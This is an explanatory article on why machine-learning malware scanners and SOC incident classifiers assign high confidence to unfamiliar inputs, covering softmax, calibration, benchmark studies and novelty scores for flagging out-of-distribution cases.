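# How AI security scanners and incident classifiers can flag unfamiliar inputs instead of scoring them confidently

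## Security scanners, incident classifiers and the inputs they were not built for

Organisations that run networks, servers and cloud services use software to detect harmful files and activity, because there is far too much data for people to read. Much of this software now relies on machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past examples instead of writing rules by hand. A security scanner inspects an object, such as a file, a piece of code, a software package, network traffic or a prompt to a chatbot, and labels it harmful or harmless. An incident classifier takes an alert or incident that another tool has raised and assigns it a type, a severity or a verdict such as "benign" or "attack".

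Security scanners and incident classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label, and people tend to read that score as the probability that the label is right. This reading is safest when the input resembles the model's training examples. When it doesn't, most tools still return a label and a score, and the output looks normal. Researchers are trying to make these tools flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a slower check.

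### From an input to an action

Most of these tools follow the same steps. Software turns the input into features, which are numbers that describe it. A model turns the features into a score for each possible label. The operator sets a threshold on the score, and a rule assigns an action to each side of it, such as blocking the file, raising an alert, closing the ticket or doing nothing.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) documents the early steps of malware classification in detail. Its software reduces each Windows program to a list of 2,568 numbers, which record features such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, which of 76 telltale strings it contains and what is in its digital signature. Of these numbers, 88 track errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malware packed or altered after compilation may not parse cleanly. A classifier trained on these lists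 returns a score, and a scanner built around it quarantines any file that scores above a threshold. A file that the parser cannot handle still gets a list, because the software can always count bytes and search for strings. For a PDF, every entry after the 696th is zero. This design is reasonable if the training data contains plenty of PDFs, but the classifier will still return a score for a PDF if the training data contains none.

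A network intrusion classifier works on flows. A flow records one conversation between two machines, including how long it lasted, how many packets went each way, how big they were and how much time separated them. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes each flow with 82 such numbers, leaving out addresses, ports and timestamps that could reveal which flows are attacks. To limit false alarms, Zaro sets the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the model's scores on held-out benign flows, so that about one benign flow in a hundred triggers an alarm. That rate holds only while benign traffic resembles the benign traffic in the public dataset Zaro used.

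Alerts from tools like these go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and responds to them. Much of its work is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, investigate or act on first. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that no alert has caught.

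Software now does part of the triage as well. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes what is probably the best-documented example. In the paper, an alert is a potential threat that a detector has picked up, and an incident is a group of alerts that share evidence, such as the same file or IP address. For every alert, the system records five categories (organisation, detector, product, type of alert, severity) and 67 numbers that Microsoft's security researchers helped to design. It combines these over all the alerts in an incident, compresses the result to about 40 numbers, and feeds them to a random forest, a model in which a few hundred decision trees vote. The trees vote on whether the incident is a true positive, a false positive, or a "benign positive", which covers incidents that are only informational.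 Analysts get a recommendation only when it clears a threshold chosen so that 90% of recommendations are correct, and they receive the remaining incidents without one.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) uses "triage" more narrowly, to mean deciding whether an incident is real, and treats the order of the queue as a separate problem. A real incident can still rank low because it can do little harm.

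The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the action that follows it. Microsoft also documents a triage agent, built on its Security Copilot product, that has only two verdicts. The agent closes an alert if it classifies it as a false positive, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as a true positive. An analyst therefore loses some time when the agent mistakes a false alarm for an attack, but a real attack leaves the queue if the agent classifies it as a false positive.

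### Inputs from outside the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data developers used to train the tool and set its scores and thresholds. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) connects the problem to the closed-world assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples. In one of its examples, a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier, which should reject the picture but will label it as a dish if it has no way to reject inputs.

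Research on image recognition distinguishes new kinds of objects from familiar objects seen under new conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles, or whose operators start using it at night. The bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new category, while night is a covariate shift because the images look different but the categories stay the same. Security tools encounter both kinds of shift, but people who have to decide what to do next need finer distinctions.

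People worry most about new attack families, meaning kinds of attack that had no examples in training. New families appear routinely. Joyce and colleagues collected files for 64 weeks, used the first 52 for training and the last 12 for testing, and found 75 malware families with ten or more files in the test period and none in the training period.

Attackers often reuse old attacks in new forms by repackaging known malware, scrambling its code or changing the timing of their traffic. Zaro strictly separates these altered attacks from real novelty, and the difference is easy to see in flow records. Attackers control when and how much their own machines send but not how the victim's server answers, so a moderately altered attack stays fairly close to the original in the 82 numbers. A new family has no such tie to anything in the training data.

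Harmless new software can also be unfamiliar to a scanner. When an update to a phone's operating system adds functions, developers start calling them, and within weeks ordinary apps have features that no app in the training set had. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) lists this among the normal causes of change in malware detection, alongside the malicious ones.

Finally, the environment or the log format can change while the attacks and the software stay the same, as when a company moves its servers to the cloud or a vendor renames a field. Customers and product teams also keep adding detectors. To keep the computation manageable, Microsoft's triage classifier replaces any detector with fewer than ten alerts with one generic value, so a new detector is likely to look like every other rare one at first. Microsoft's ranking system ignores components that were absent from its training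 data until the next training round, so that unfamiliar metadata cannot raise an incident's rank without good reason. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the new part of the input is not reflected in the score. The ranking system's engineers do monitor the rate of unseen components separately.

How unfamiliar an input is and how dangerous it is are separate quantities. A payroll program is unfamiliar on the day of its release, but it is harmless. Harmful activity can be familiar, as with a fifteen-year-old worm, or look routine, since an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave the same kind of log entries as an ordinary working day. A tool that combines the two quantities into one score will either block a lot of new software or let through a lot of new attacks.

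OOD describes a single input. Drift is a change over time, in the inputs themselves or in how inputs relate to the correct labels. Alam and colleagues break it down with the notation of probability, where x stands for the features and y for the label:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes: the files or flows look different from before.
- In label shift, p(y) changes: attacks become more or less common.
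- In concept shift, p(y|x) changes: the same features now point to a different label, for instance because attackers have taken up an administration tool that used to be a sign of routine maintenance.

These are hard to tell apart with a finite sample, and security researchers commonly call all of them concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) follows earlier work in classifying the change as sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Drift is a change in the stream of files as a whole, so one odd file is not drift, and a stream can drift a long way without any single file looking odd.

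### Why security is a hard place for this

Malware authors pack and obfuscate their programs and try new strategies specifically to get past detectors. In most other uses of machine learning, the world changes without regard to the model, but in security some of the change is a deliberate attempt to evade it. An attacker who finds a type of input that the tool confidently misclassifies has every reason to keep using it.

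Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. A classifier that catches all 100 and raises a false alarm on just 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. A novelty flag has the same problem, since most new things on a network are harmless too. Rarity also limits the training data. Of the 6,787 malware families that Joyce and colleagues identified, 3,124 had five files or fewer, so a tool can have a family in its training set and still have very few examples of it.

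Correct labels arrive late or not at all. Joyce and colleagues looked up every file on VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products, within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. They called a file benign only if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious only if five or more unrelated products flagged it. In 6,315 cases, no product flagged the file at first, but enough did later for it to count as malicious. The dataset leaves out files that met neither definition, which removes some of the most doubtful cases from any test that uses it. Alam and colleagues attribute the delays to queues for automated analysis and a shortage of human analysts. In SOCs, many incidents never get a grade, and Freitas and Gharib add that analysts don't share a standard definition of a benign positive.

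The last difficulty is the closed label set, a fixed list from which the classifier must always choose. An open label set adds a way to answer "none of these". Researchers use the term open set recognition for the task of sorting inputs into known classes while catching those that belong to unknown ones.

### The tenth attack family

UNSW-NB15, a widely used collection of network traffic from the University of New South Wales, illustrates the difference. *NBcoded* (2021) describes the dataset's attack traffic as synthetic and lists nine families: fuzzers, analysis, backdoors, denial of service (DoS), exploits, generic, reconnaissance, shellcode and worms. *Towards Developing Network forensic mechanism for Botnet Activities in the IoT* (2017) explains that a fuzzer sends large amounts of random data to a system to try to crash it, reconnaissance gathers information before an attack, and a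 DoS attack tries to make a system stop responding.

Suppose an operator trains a classifier on such data with ten labels, the nine families plus "benign". Months later, an attack from a tenth family, data theft, begins. A program on a compromised server sends out a customer database in small pieces, over many short connections at regular intervals. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its ten labels, none of which is correct.

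It may label the traffic "DoS, 97%", since many short, regular connections look a bit like a flood. The analyst gets an alert, which is better than nothing, but then follows the DoS procedure, which is to check that the service is up, limit the rate of connections, and close the ticket once everything responds normally. The database's contents continue to leave the network, only more slowly. The high score adds to the harm because it discourages the analyst from asking whether the traffic is really a flood.

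A classifier may label data theft "benign" if the stolen data leaves in small amounts at regular intervals, because backup software and usage reporting send data the same way. No alert is raised, so the security operations center has nothing to triage. If the operator later retrains the model on its own verdicts, the theft enters the training data as an example of harmless traffic. Alam and colleagues call this kind of self-reinforcing error "self-poisoning".

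The classifier can also answer "unknown, needs review", which requires an open label set. *MI²DAS* (2026), a design for industrial networks, takes a similar approach with two layers. The first separates normal from abnormal traffic, and the second sorts the abnormal traffic into known attacks and a pool of unknown ones, which is later used to update the model. An analyst who opens a case that hasn't been mislabeled has a fair chance of noticing where the data is going. But the company's new backup program may well get the same flag on its first night, and somebody has to review both. The unknown pool also doesn't help with a theft that the first layer has already passed as normal.

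Nobody can collect examples of everything else, so adding an eleventh label called "other" and training on it would not be enough. Designers have to start from the reasons why a confidence score can stay high far from the training data, because those reasons limit what a stricter threshold can do. They then need a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is, and an abstention rule, which decides when the tool should return no label and hand the case over. Scanners and triage agents built on language models produce text as well as scores, so they need their own methods. Abstained cases have to reach SOC analysts in usable form and in numbers the team can handle. Somebody also has to notice when the whole stream has drifted, update the tool, and test whether it flags the tenth family at all, preferably using families withheld from training.

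## Why a confidence score can be high on an input the tool has never seen

A classifier can label a data theft "DoS, 97%" without malfunctioning, because its score comes from a formula that only compares the known labels with each other. The formula doesn't check whether any of them fits the input.

### How softmax divides 100% among the known labels

A linear classifier or neural network starts by computing one number for each label, known as a logit. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and a higher one means more evidence for its label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into percentages. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes all the numbers positive, and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

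pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit for label i, n is the number of labels and pᵢ is the share that label i receives. The shares always add up to 100%, so no share is left for "none of these". The tool returns the label with the largest share and reports that share as its confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9 and 8 give shares of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of −8 and −9. Two very low logits might indicate that neither label fits, but softmax discards that information when it divides by the sum.

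A linear classifier with two labels, "attack" and "benign", can show how this goes wrong. It computes a logit for each label by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the products, with no constant (bias) term. If a flow's logits are 0.5 for "attack" and −0.5 for "benign", raising e to those powers gives 1.65 and 0.61, so "attack" receives 1.65 out of 2.26, or 73%.

In a second flow, every feature is ten times as large. The logits are also ten times as large, at 5 and −5, and the confidence rises above 99.99%. If the training data contains plenty of flows like the first and none like the second, the classifier assigns much higher confidence to the flow it has less basis for classifying. A bias term would only delay this, because it stays fixed while the rest of the logit grows.

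The confidence score here reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between the two labels. This makes sense near the training data, where the inputs close to the boundary are the doubtful ones. But an input that is far from both the boundary and all the training data will also get a high score.

### Far from the training data

ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, have the same problem as linear classifiers, even though they can draw much more complicated boundaries. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the network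 divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

The proof relies on multiplying all of an input's features by a larger and larger number, which moves the input along a straight line from one region to the next. Because the regions are convex, the input can't re-enter one it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so it eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From then on, the network behaves like the linear classifier above. The logits move apart in proportion to the scale, and the largest share approaches 100%.

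This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have identical weights in the final region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very mild. They point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs won't catch these cases, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 100%.

They also tested the effect on four image classifiers by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, between 8 and 10 for two classifiers of small photographs, and 28 for a classifier of house numbers. Training the networks to assign equal confidence to every label when shown noise raised the median factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit classifier, but left it at 9.9 for one of the photograph classifiers.

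The theorem assumes that features can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled-up noise back into that range, the ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of it. Many security features, such as byte counts and durations, have no natural maximum, but developers often take their logarithms or clip them to a fixed range. The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that nothing in a ReLU network makes its confidence fall with distance from the training data, not as a prediction of the score for any particular new attack.

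Other designs lose confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples, assigns nearly equal confidence to every label once the input is far enough away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Both guarantees apply only far from the training data, so they help little with a new attack family whose features lie close to those of ordinary traffic.

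Many security tools use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a flow has more than 10,000 packets, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. In a simple classification tree, the score for each label is the share of training examples in that leaf with that label. Suppose 97% of the training flows with more than 10,000 packets were attacks, and the tree applies no further tests to them. A flow with 10,001 packets and a flow with ten billion would then both score 97% for "attack". Beyond the last threshold, the score stays the same no matter how far the input is from the training examples.

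Research on regression trees, which predict quantities instead of labels, describes the same behaviour. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that a random forest's prediction outside the training data stays close to the value of the nearest training samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) adds that these constant predictions often become overconfident when the data shifts. A random forest has some protection because its trees may give different predictions for a strange input, but they may also all give the same one. If a scanner trained only on Windows programs receives a PDF, each tree sends it left or right like any other file.

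### Calibration and temperature scaling

Developers can check whether a tool's confidence scores match how often its labels are right. A tool is calibrated if 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(label is right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of how far a tool falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, developers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

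ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. The following made-up example has 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 45 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5.5 percentage points on average.

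A tool with a low ECE can still be useless. If one flow in a hundred is an attack, a detector that reports a 1% chance of attack for every flow is perfectly calibrated but can't tell attacks from normal traffic. ECE is also an average over whatever test data the developers chose. If a million test flows include 100 from a new attack family, and the tool mislabels all 100 with full confidence, those errors add at most 0.0001 to the ECE.

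In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 4% and 10% on most of their image and text datasets. They attribute this to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further by raising its confidence in those answers. Large networks have the capacity to do this, and their confidence ends up higher than their accuracy on new data.

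Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that best fits the probabilities to a held-out set of labelled examples, and a T above 1 lowers the confidence. On one 110-layer image network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The top label never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the largest logit largest. The order of confidence scores across inputs also stays much the same, which is why Rabanser (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025) argues that calibration alone can't fix a tool that ranks its wrong answers above its right ones.

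In the two-label example, a temperature T of 2 lowers the first flow's confidence from 73% to 62%. The flow ten times as large drops from above 99.99% to 99.3%, and one a hundred times as large still gets practically 100%. The only effect of a fixed temperature is that an input has to lie T times as far out to reach the same confidence.

Temperature scaling also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The temperature, T, corrects the average overconfidence on that data. An unfamiliar input comes from a different distribution, and the correct temperature for it, if one exists, could have any value.

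### What happened when researchers shifted the data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on inputs that differed from their training data. They rotated images of digits, applied 80 kinds of distortion to photographs, and gave text classifiers documents on topics outside their training data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and small shifts, but its calibration error rose considerably as the shifts grew. With most of the methods they tried, a network trained on digits often gave high confidence to images that weren't digits.

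Of their test datasets, the advertising data is the most like security logs. It had 37 million examples, each with 26 categorical features, and the researchers randomly replaced some of the category values to imitate values that appear and disappear over time. Security logs change in a similar way when a vendor renames a log field or a customer adds a detector. On the shifted data, temperature scaling made the model's probabilities less accurate than they were without scaling. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did best in most of the tests, but they also got worse as the shift increased.

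Both papers studied networks that are now old. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer image models and found much the same limits. Recalibration after training helped a lot on familiar data and mild distortions, but the benefit faded quickly as the shifts grew, and severe shifts sometimes left recalibrated models worse calibrated than before. The newer models still had lower calibration error than older ones, even under severe shifts. For malware classifiers, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, warn that good accuracy under drift is little evidence that the confidence scores are still reliable.

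### The VX-One study

The most direct evidence on network attacks comes from a preprint of October 2026 by a single independent researcher. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, built a small neural network that produces three outputs for each event: the probability that it is an attack, the attack family, and a severity level. The study used three public datasets:

- UNSW-NB15, the collection with nine attack families, has about 149,000 flows for training and 82,000 for testing.
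- CIC-IDS2017 has 2.83 million flows recorded over five days. Santillana used a version with corrected labels and split it in two ways, once with all the days mixed together and once by day, with Friday's traffic held back for the test.
- EMBER2024 has 3.85 million files in this study, with the later weeks held back.

The comparison models were XGBoost (500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), a random forest of 300 trees, a plain neural network, and Kitsune, an anomaly detector that learns only from benign traffic. All received the same features. Santillana applied temperature scaling to every model except Kitsune, which got a similar correction.

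On the by-day split, calibration got much worse for every supervised model. Santillana summarises the change as a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.04 to 0.40. The low figure seems to come from UNSW-NB15, where every supervised model had an ECE of 0.066 or less, while the high figure comes from Friday's traffic in CIC-IDS2017, where the models ranged from 0.39 to 0.45. Comparing two datasets this way is not ideal, but the rise within CIC-IDS2017 looks even larger, since the ECE was at most 0.001 with all the days mixed together.

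On the by-day split, the scores still partly separated attacks from benign flows. Santillana measures this separation with AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign flow, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. VX-One averaged 0.73 and XGBoost 0.64 over three training runs, compared with about 0.98 for both on UNSW-NB15. To catch 95% of Friday's attacks, VX-One would have had to flag 57% of the benign flows, and XGBoost, the random forest and the plain neural network would have had to flag every benign flow.

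VX-One's average also combines two very different results. Friday's attacks were a distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines flood a target, and a port scan, which looks for services that an attacker could exploit. The training days included other denial-of-service attacks but no port scans. VX-One's AUROC was 0.99 on the DDoS traffic and 0.56 on the port-scan traffic. It therefore ranked a familiar kind of attack well even on a new day, but did little better than chance on a new kind.

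Santillana then tried to correct the probabilities and measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign flow). Lower is better, and a detector that assigned 50% to every flow would score 0.25. A correction curve fitted on earlier labelled traffic reduced the score from 0.125 to 0.056 on the DDoS part. On the port-scan part, even a correction that used labels from the DDoS traffic only reduced it from 0.539 to 0.504, because the model was confidently wrong about so many port scans that corrections learned from older traffic could not fix its probabilities.

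Kitsune failed in the opposite way. On UNSW-NB15, its probabilities were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.037, but its AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, so they were of little use for telling attacks from normal traffic.

#### Withholding one family at a time

Santillana also retrained the model once for each attack family, leaving that family out of the training data and then testing the model on it. This comes close to the case of the tenth attack family. On UNSW-NB15, VX-One's attack detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for all nine families and above 0.95 for eight. The best comparison models performed about equally well.

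On CIC-IDS2017 with the days mixed, the results varied much more. VX-One scored 0.98 on web attacks and 0.97 on password guessing, but 0.43 on reconnaissance, which is worse than chance. Santillana attributes the low score to the data, because a single flow from a port scan looks like a normal client opening a connection, and a scan only becomes visible across many flows. But XGBoost reached 0.83 on the same flows, so the data can't be the whole explanation, and Santillana reports the result as a loss for VX-One.

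Detecting an attack is easier than recognizing that its family is unknown. For these two datasets, VX-One abstains from naming a family when its largest probability is below a threshold. Santillana tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99 on the withheld families and averaged the results. On UNSW-NB15, with a threshold of 0.5, VX-One abstained on 37.5% of the flows and gave 55.0% the name of a known but wrong attack family. At 0.99, it abstained on 97.3% and gave a wrong attack name to only 0.66%. The experiment covers only flows from withheld families, so operators would also need to know how many familiar flows a threshold of 0.99 would send to their analysts.

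The same thresholds failed on CIC-IDS2017. At 0.5, VX-One almost never abstained, and at 0.99 it abstained on only 17.8% of the withheld flows. It ranked "normal" as the most likely label for about 94.5% of those flows. For five of the seven families, the median confidence on the withheld flows was at least 99.9%, so a threshold could hardly separate them from familiar traffic.

This result fits Guo and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence. The mixed version of CIC-IDS2017 is so easy that the supervised models classify it almost perfectly, and further training can then push their confidence towards 100%. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the scores, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit, and VX-One takes the logarithm of its features and clips them at ±8.

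Giving the classifier an "unknown" label helped where suitable examples existed. EMBER2024 includes 2.19 million training files without a known family, and Santillana trained VX-One to label them "unknown". When a malware family called Wacatac changed during the test weeks, the classifier recognised only 13% of its files but labelled 85% of them "unknown" instead of naming another family. However, removing the label raised the average score for naming families by 11.2 points.

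Adding an "unknown" option had little effect without training. Santillana gave 2,021 flows from UNSW-NB15 to two commercial decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1, without adapting either to network traffic. Their AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.54. When Santillana added "unknown" to Jev's list of answers, the model chose it for 0.35% of the flows.

The study deserves some caution because it is one person's preprint, many of the withheld-family results come from a single training run, and the evidence for the collapse under drift comes from one Friday of traffic in 2017. Santillana also notes that withholding a benchmark family is not the same as facing a new real-world attack. But the study reports several results unfavorable to its own model, and the collapse agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found in other fields. The exact figures may not carry over to other networks, but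 the failure of one threshold on two fairly similar datasets is reason enough not to copy a threshold from one deployment to another.

### Where plain confidence works

Softmax confidence is still useful, because the classifier already computes it and temperature scaling usually makes it fairly accurate on familiar inputs. An operator who wants to send the most doubtful one per cent of ordinary alerts to an analyst can reasonably start with it.

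A cutoff on the confidence score also catches some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues measured how well the confidence of ordinarily trained networks separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A network trained on handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.97 against pictures of clothing and above 0.99 against greyscale photographs. A network trained on house numbers scored about 0.94 against several sets of photographs. In Ovadia and colleagues' text experiment, most methods spread their probabilities most evenly on text from a completely different source, so a cutoff would have caught much of that text.

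The signal gets weaker when the original task is harder. Hein and colleagues' network, which sorted small photographs into ten kinds, had an AUROC of 0.85 against house numbers. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. For a network that sorted photographs into 100 kinds, the AUROC against other image sets was between 0.69 and 0.74.

Plain confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs when someone deliberately tries to raise it. Hein and colleagues started from images of random noise and searched nearby for versions that raised a network's confidence. Average confidence rose to 100% for all four networks, and the AUROC fell to 0.035 or lower, meaning the altered noise almost always scored higher than genuine images. An attacker who can submit files to a scanner and read its scores can attempt a similar search, so plain confidence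 is much safer against inputs that are unfamiliar by accident than against those designed to fool it.

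## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Novelty scores measure how much an input differs from the training data. Most come from the model itself or from a second model that runs alongside it. But the software that prepares the input can often detect that something is missing or new before any model runs, and these checks take little compute.

### Checks before the model runs

A scanner should record whether its parser could read the file. For an encrypted archive, the parser may recover little more than a name and a size, but the classifier still returns a score based on them. The EMBER2024 software passes parsing errors to the model as features, but the person who reads the verdict needs to see them too. The scanner should also report when it has read only part of a file, since a verdict based on the first 10 MB of a 200 MB installer covers 5% of it.

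The next check concerns the feature vocabulary, the list of field names, permissions or function names that developers fixed during training. For *CADE* (2021), Yang, Guo and colleagues built one for Android apps by keeping only the names that appeared in the training data, which left 7,218 features in one experiment, and then dropping those that hardly varied, which left 1,340. An app that calls a function introduced after training therefore gets the same feature values as an otherwise identical app that doesn't call it.

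Encoding network features can hide novelty in the same way. According to its supplement, *CADE* (2021) encodes a flow's protocol in three positions, one each for TCP, UDP and IPv6, and any value absent from the training data becomes all zeros. It also sorts destination ports into three groups by how often they occur, so a port that appeared in one training flow gets the same encoding as a port that appeared in 900.

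The software should count function names outside its vocabulary before discarding them, because any score computed from the remaining features will be the same for two inputs that differ only in the discarded names. If an app calls 200 functions and 14 are outside the vocabulary, the unknown share is 14/200, or 7%. This novelty score is limited because it rises for harmless apps after every system update and stays at zero for an attack that uses only familiar functions.

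An incident classifier also needs a separate field that marks when a log source is missing. Without it, a login feed that has stopped looks the same as a quiet day, because both show zero failed logins. Researchers can avoid this problem by deleting incomplete records, as Zaro did with flows that had missing or infinite values, but an operator can't delete live traffic and needs a rule for handling incomplete records.

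A scanner that couldn't read a file should report "not scanned" and the reason, never "clean". A partly read file should have its own status. Otherwise a dashboard will count locked archives as harmless files, and an attacker can get a clean verdict just by breaking the parser.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The cheapest model-based scores reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. Maximum softmax probability takes the largest of the softmax shares, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with doubt:

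novelty = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

A simple novelty score is 1 minus the probability of the classifier's top label, so "DoS, 97%" scores 0.03. With ten labels, the maximum is 0.9, when every label gets 10%. The score fails whenever the classifier is confidently wrong, and how often that happens depends heavily on the data. The supplement to *CADE* reports that this score has an average F1 of 0.91 on unseen Android malware families and 0.56 on unseen network attacks. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are new) and recall (the share of new inputs that the tool flags), and a perfect score is 1. Even so, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that this score competes with much more elaborate ones on standard image benchmarks.

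The energy score keeps some of the information that softmax discards. *CORE* (2026) describes it as the "log-sum-exp" of the logits, which means raising e to each logit, adding the results and taking the logarithm. With a minus sign, higher values mean less familiar inputs:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

An input with logits of 9 and 8 has an energy of −9.3, while one with logits of −8 and −9 has an energy of 7.7. Softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, so only the energy score shows that neither label fits the second input well.

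But the energy score can also fall as an input moves away from the training data. The linear classifier's earlier logits of 0.5 and −0.5 give an energy of about −0.8. Multiplying every feature by ten changes the logits to 5 and −5 and lowers the energy to −5.0, so the stranger flow looks more familiar. *CORE* points out that all scores of this type miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident logits.

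### Distance from the training data

Other scores compare the input directly with the training examples, usually by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes just before its logits. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z is from the average embedding μ of each class, and takes the smallest result:

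novelty = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the formula adds up squared distances measured in standard deviations, so a difference counts for more in a number that usually varies less within the class. Suppose an embedding has two numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a new input differs from the class average by 2 in both. The first contributes (2/2)² = 1 and the second (2/0.5)² = 16, so the score is 17.

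This only works if the network has learned features that set the unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

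Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't summarise each class with an average. It is the distance from the new embedding to the k-th closest training example:

novelty = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If the five closest examples are at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1, the score is 0.2 for k = 1 and 2.1 for k = 5. A larger k prevents a single odd or mislabelled training file near the input from making it look familiar. It also makes small families look unfamiliar. If a malware family has only five training files, its known members may score as new with k = 10 unless another family lies nearby.

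### Disagreement and models of normal data

An ensemble's disagreement is the variance of the probabilities that its separately trained models give to a label:

novelty = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M

Here M is the number of models and p̄ is the average of their probabilities. Suppose five models give "attack" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.108. If all five had given 0.6, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero. That can happen when an input is familiar but ambiguous, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't change the answer. The method fails when the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they usually share training data and features. Li and colleagues therefore include ensembles among the remedies that don't fix the basic problem.

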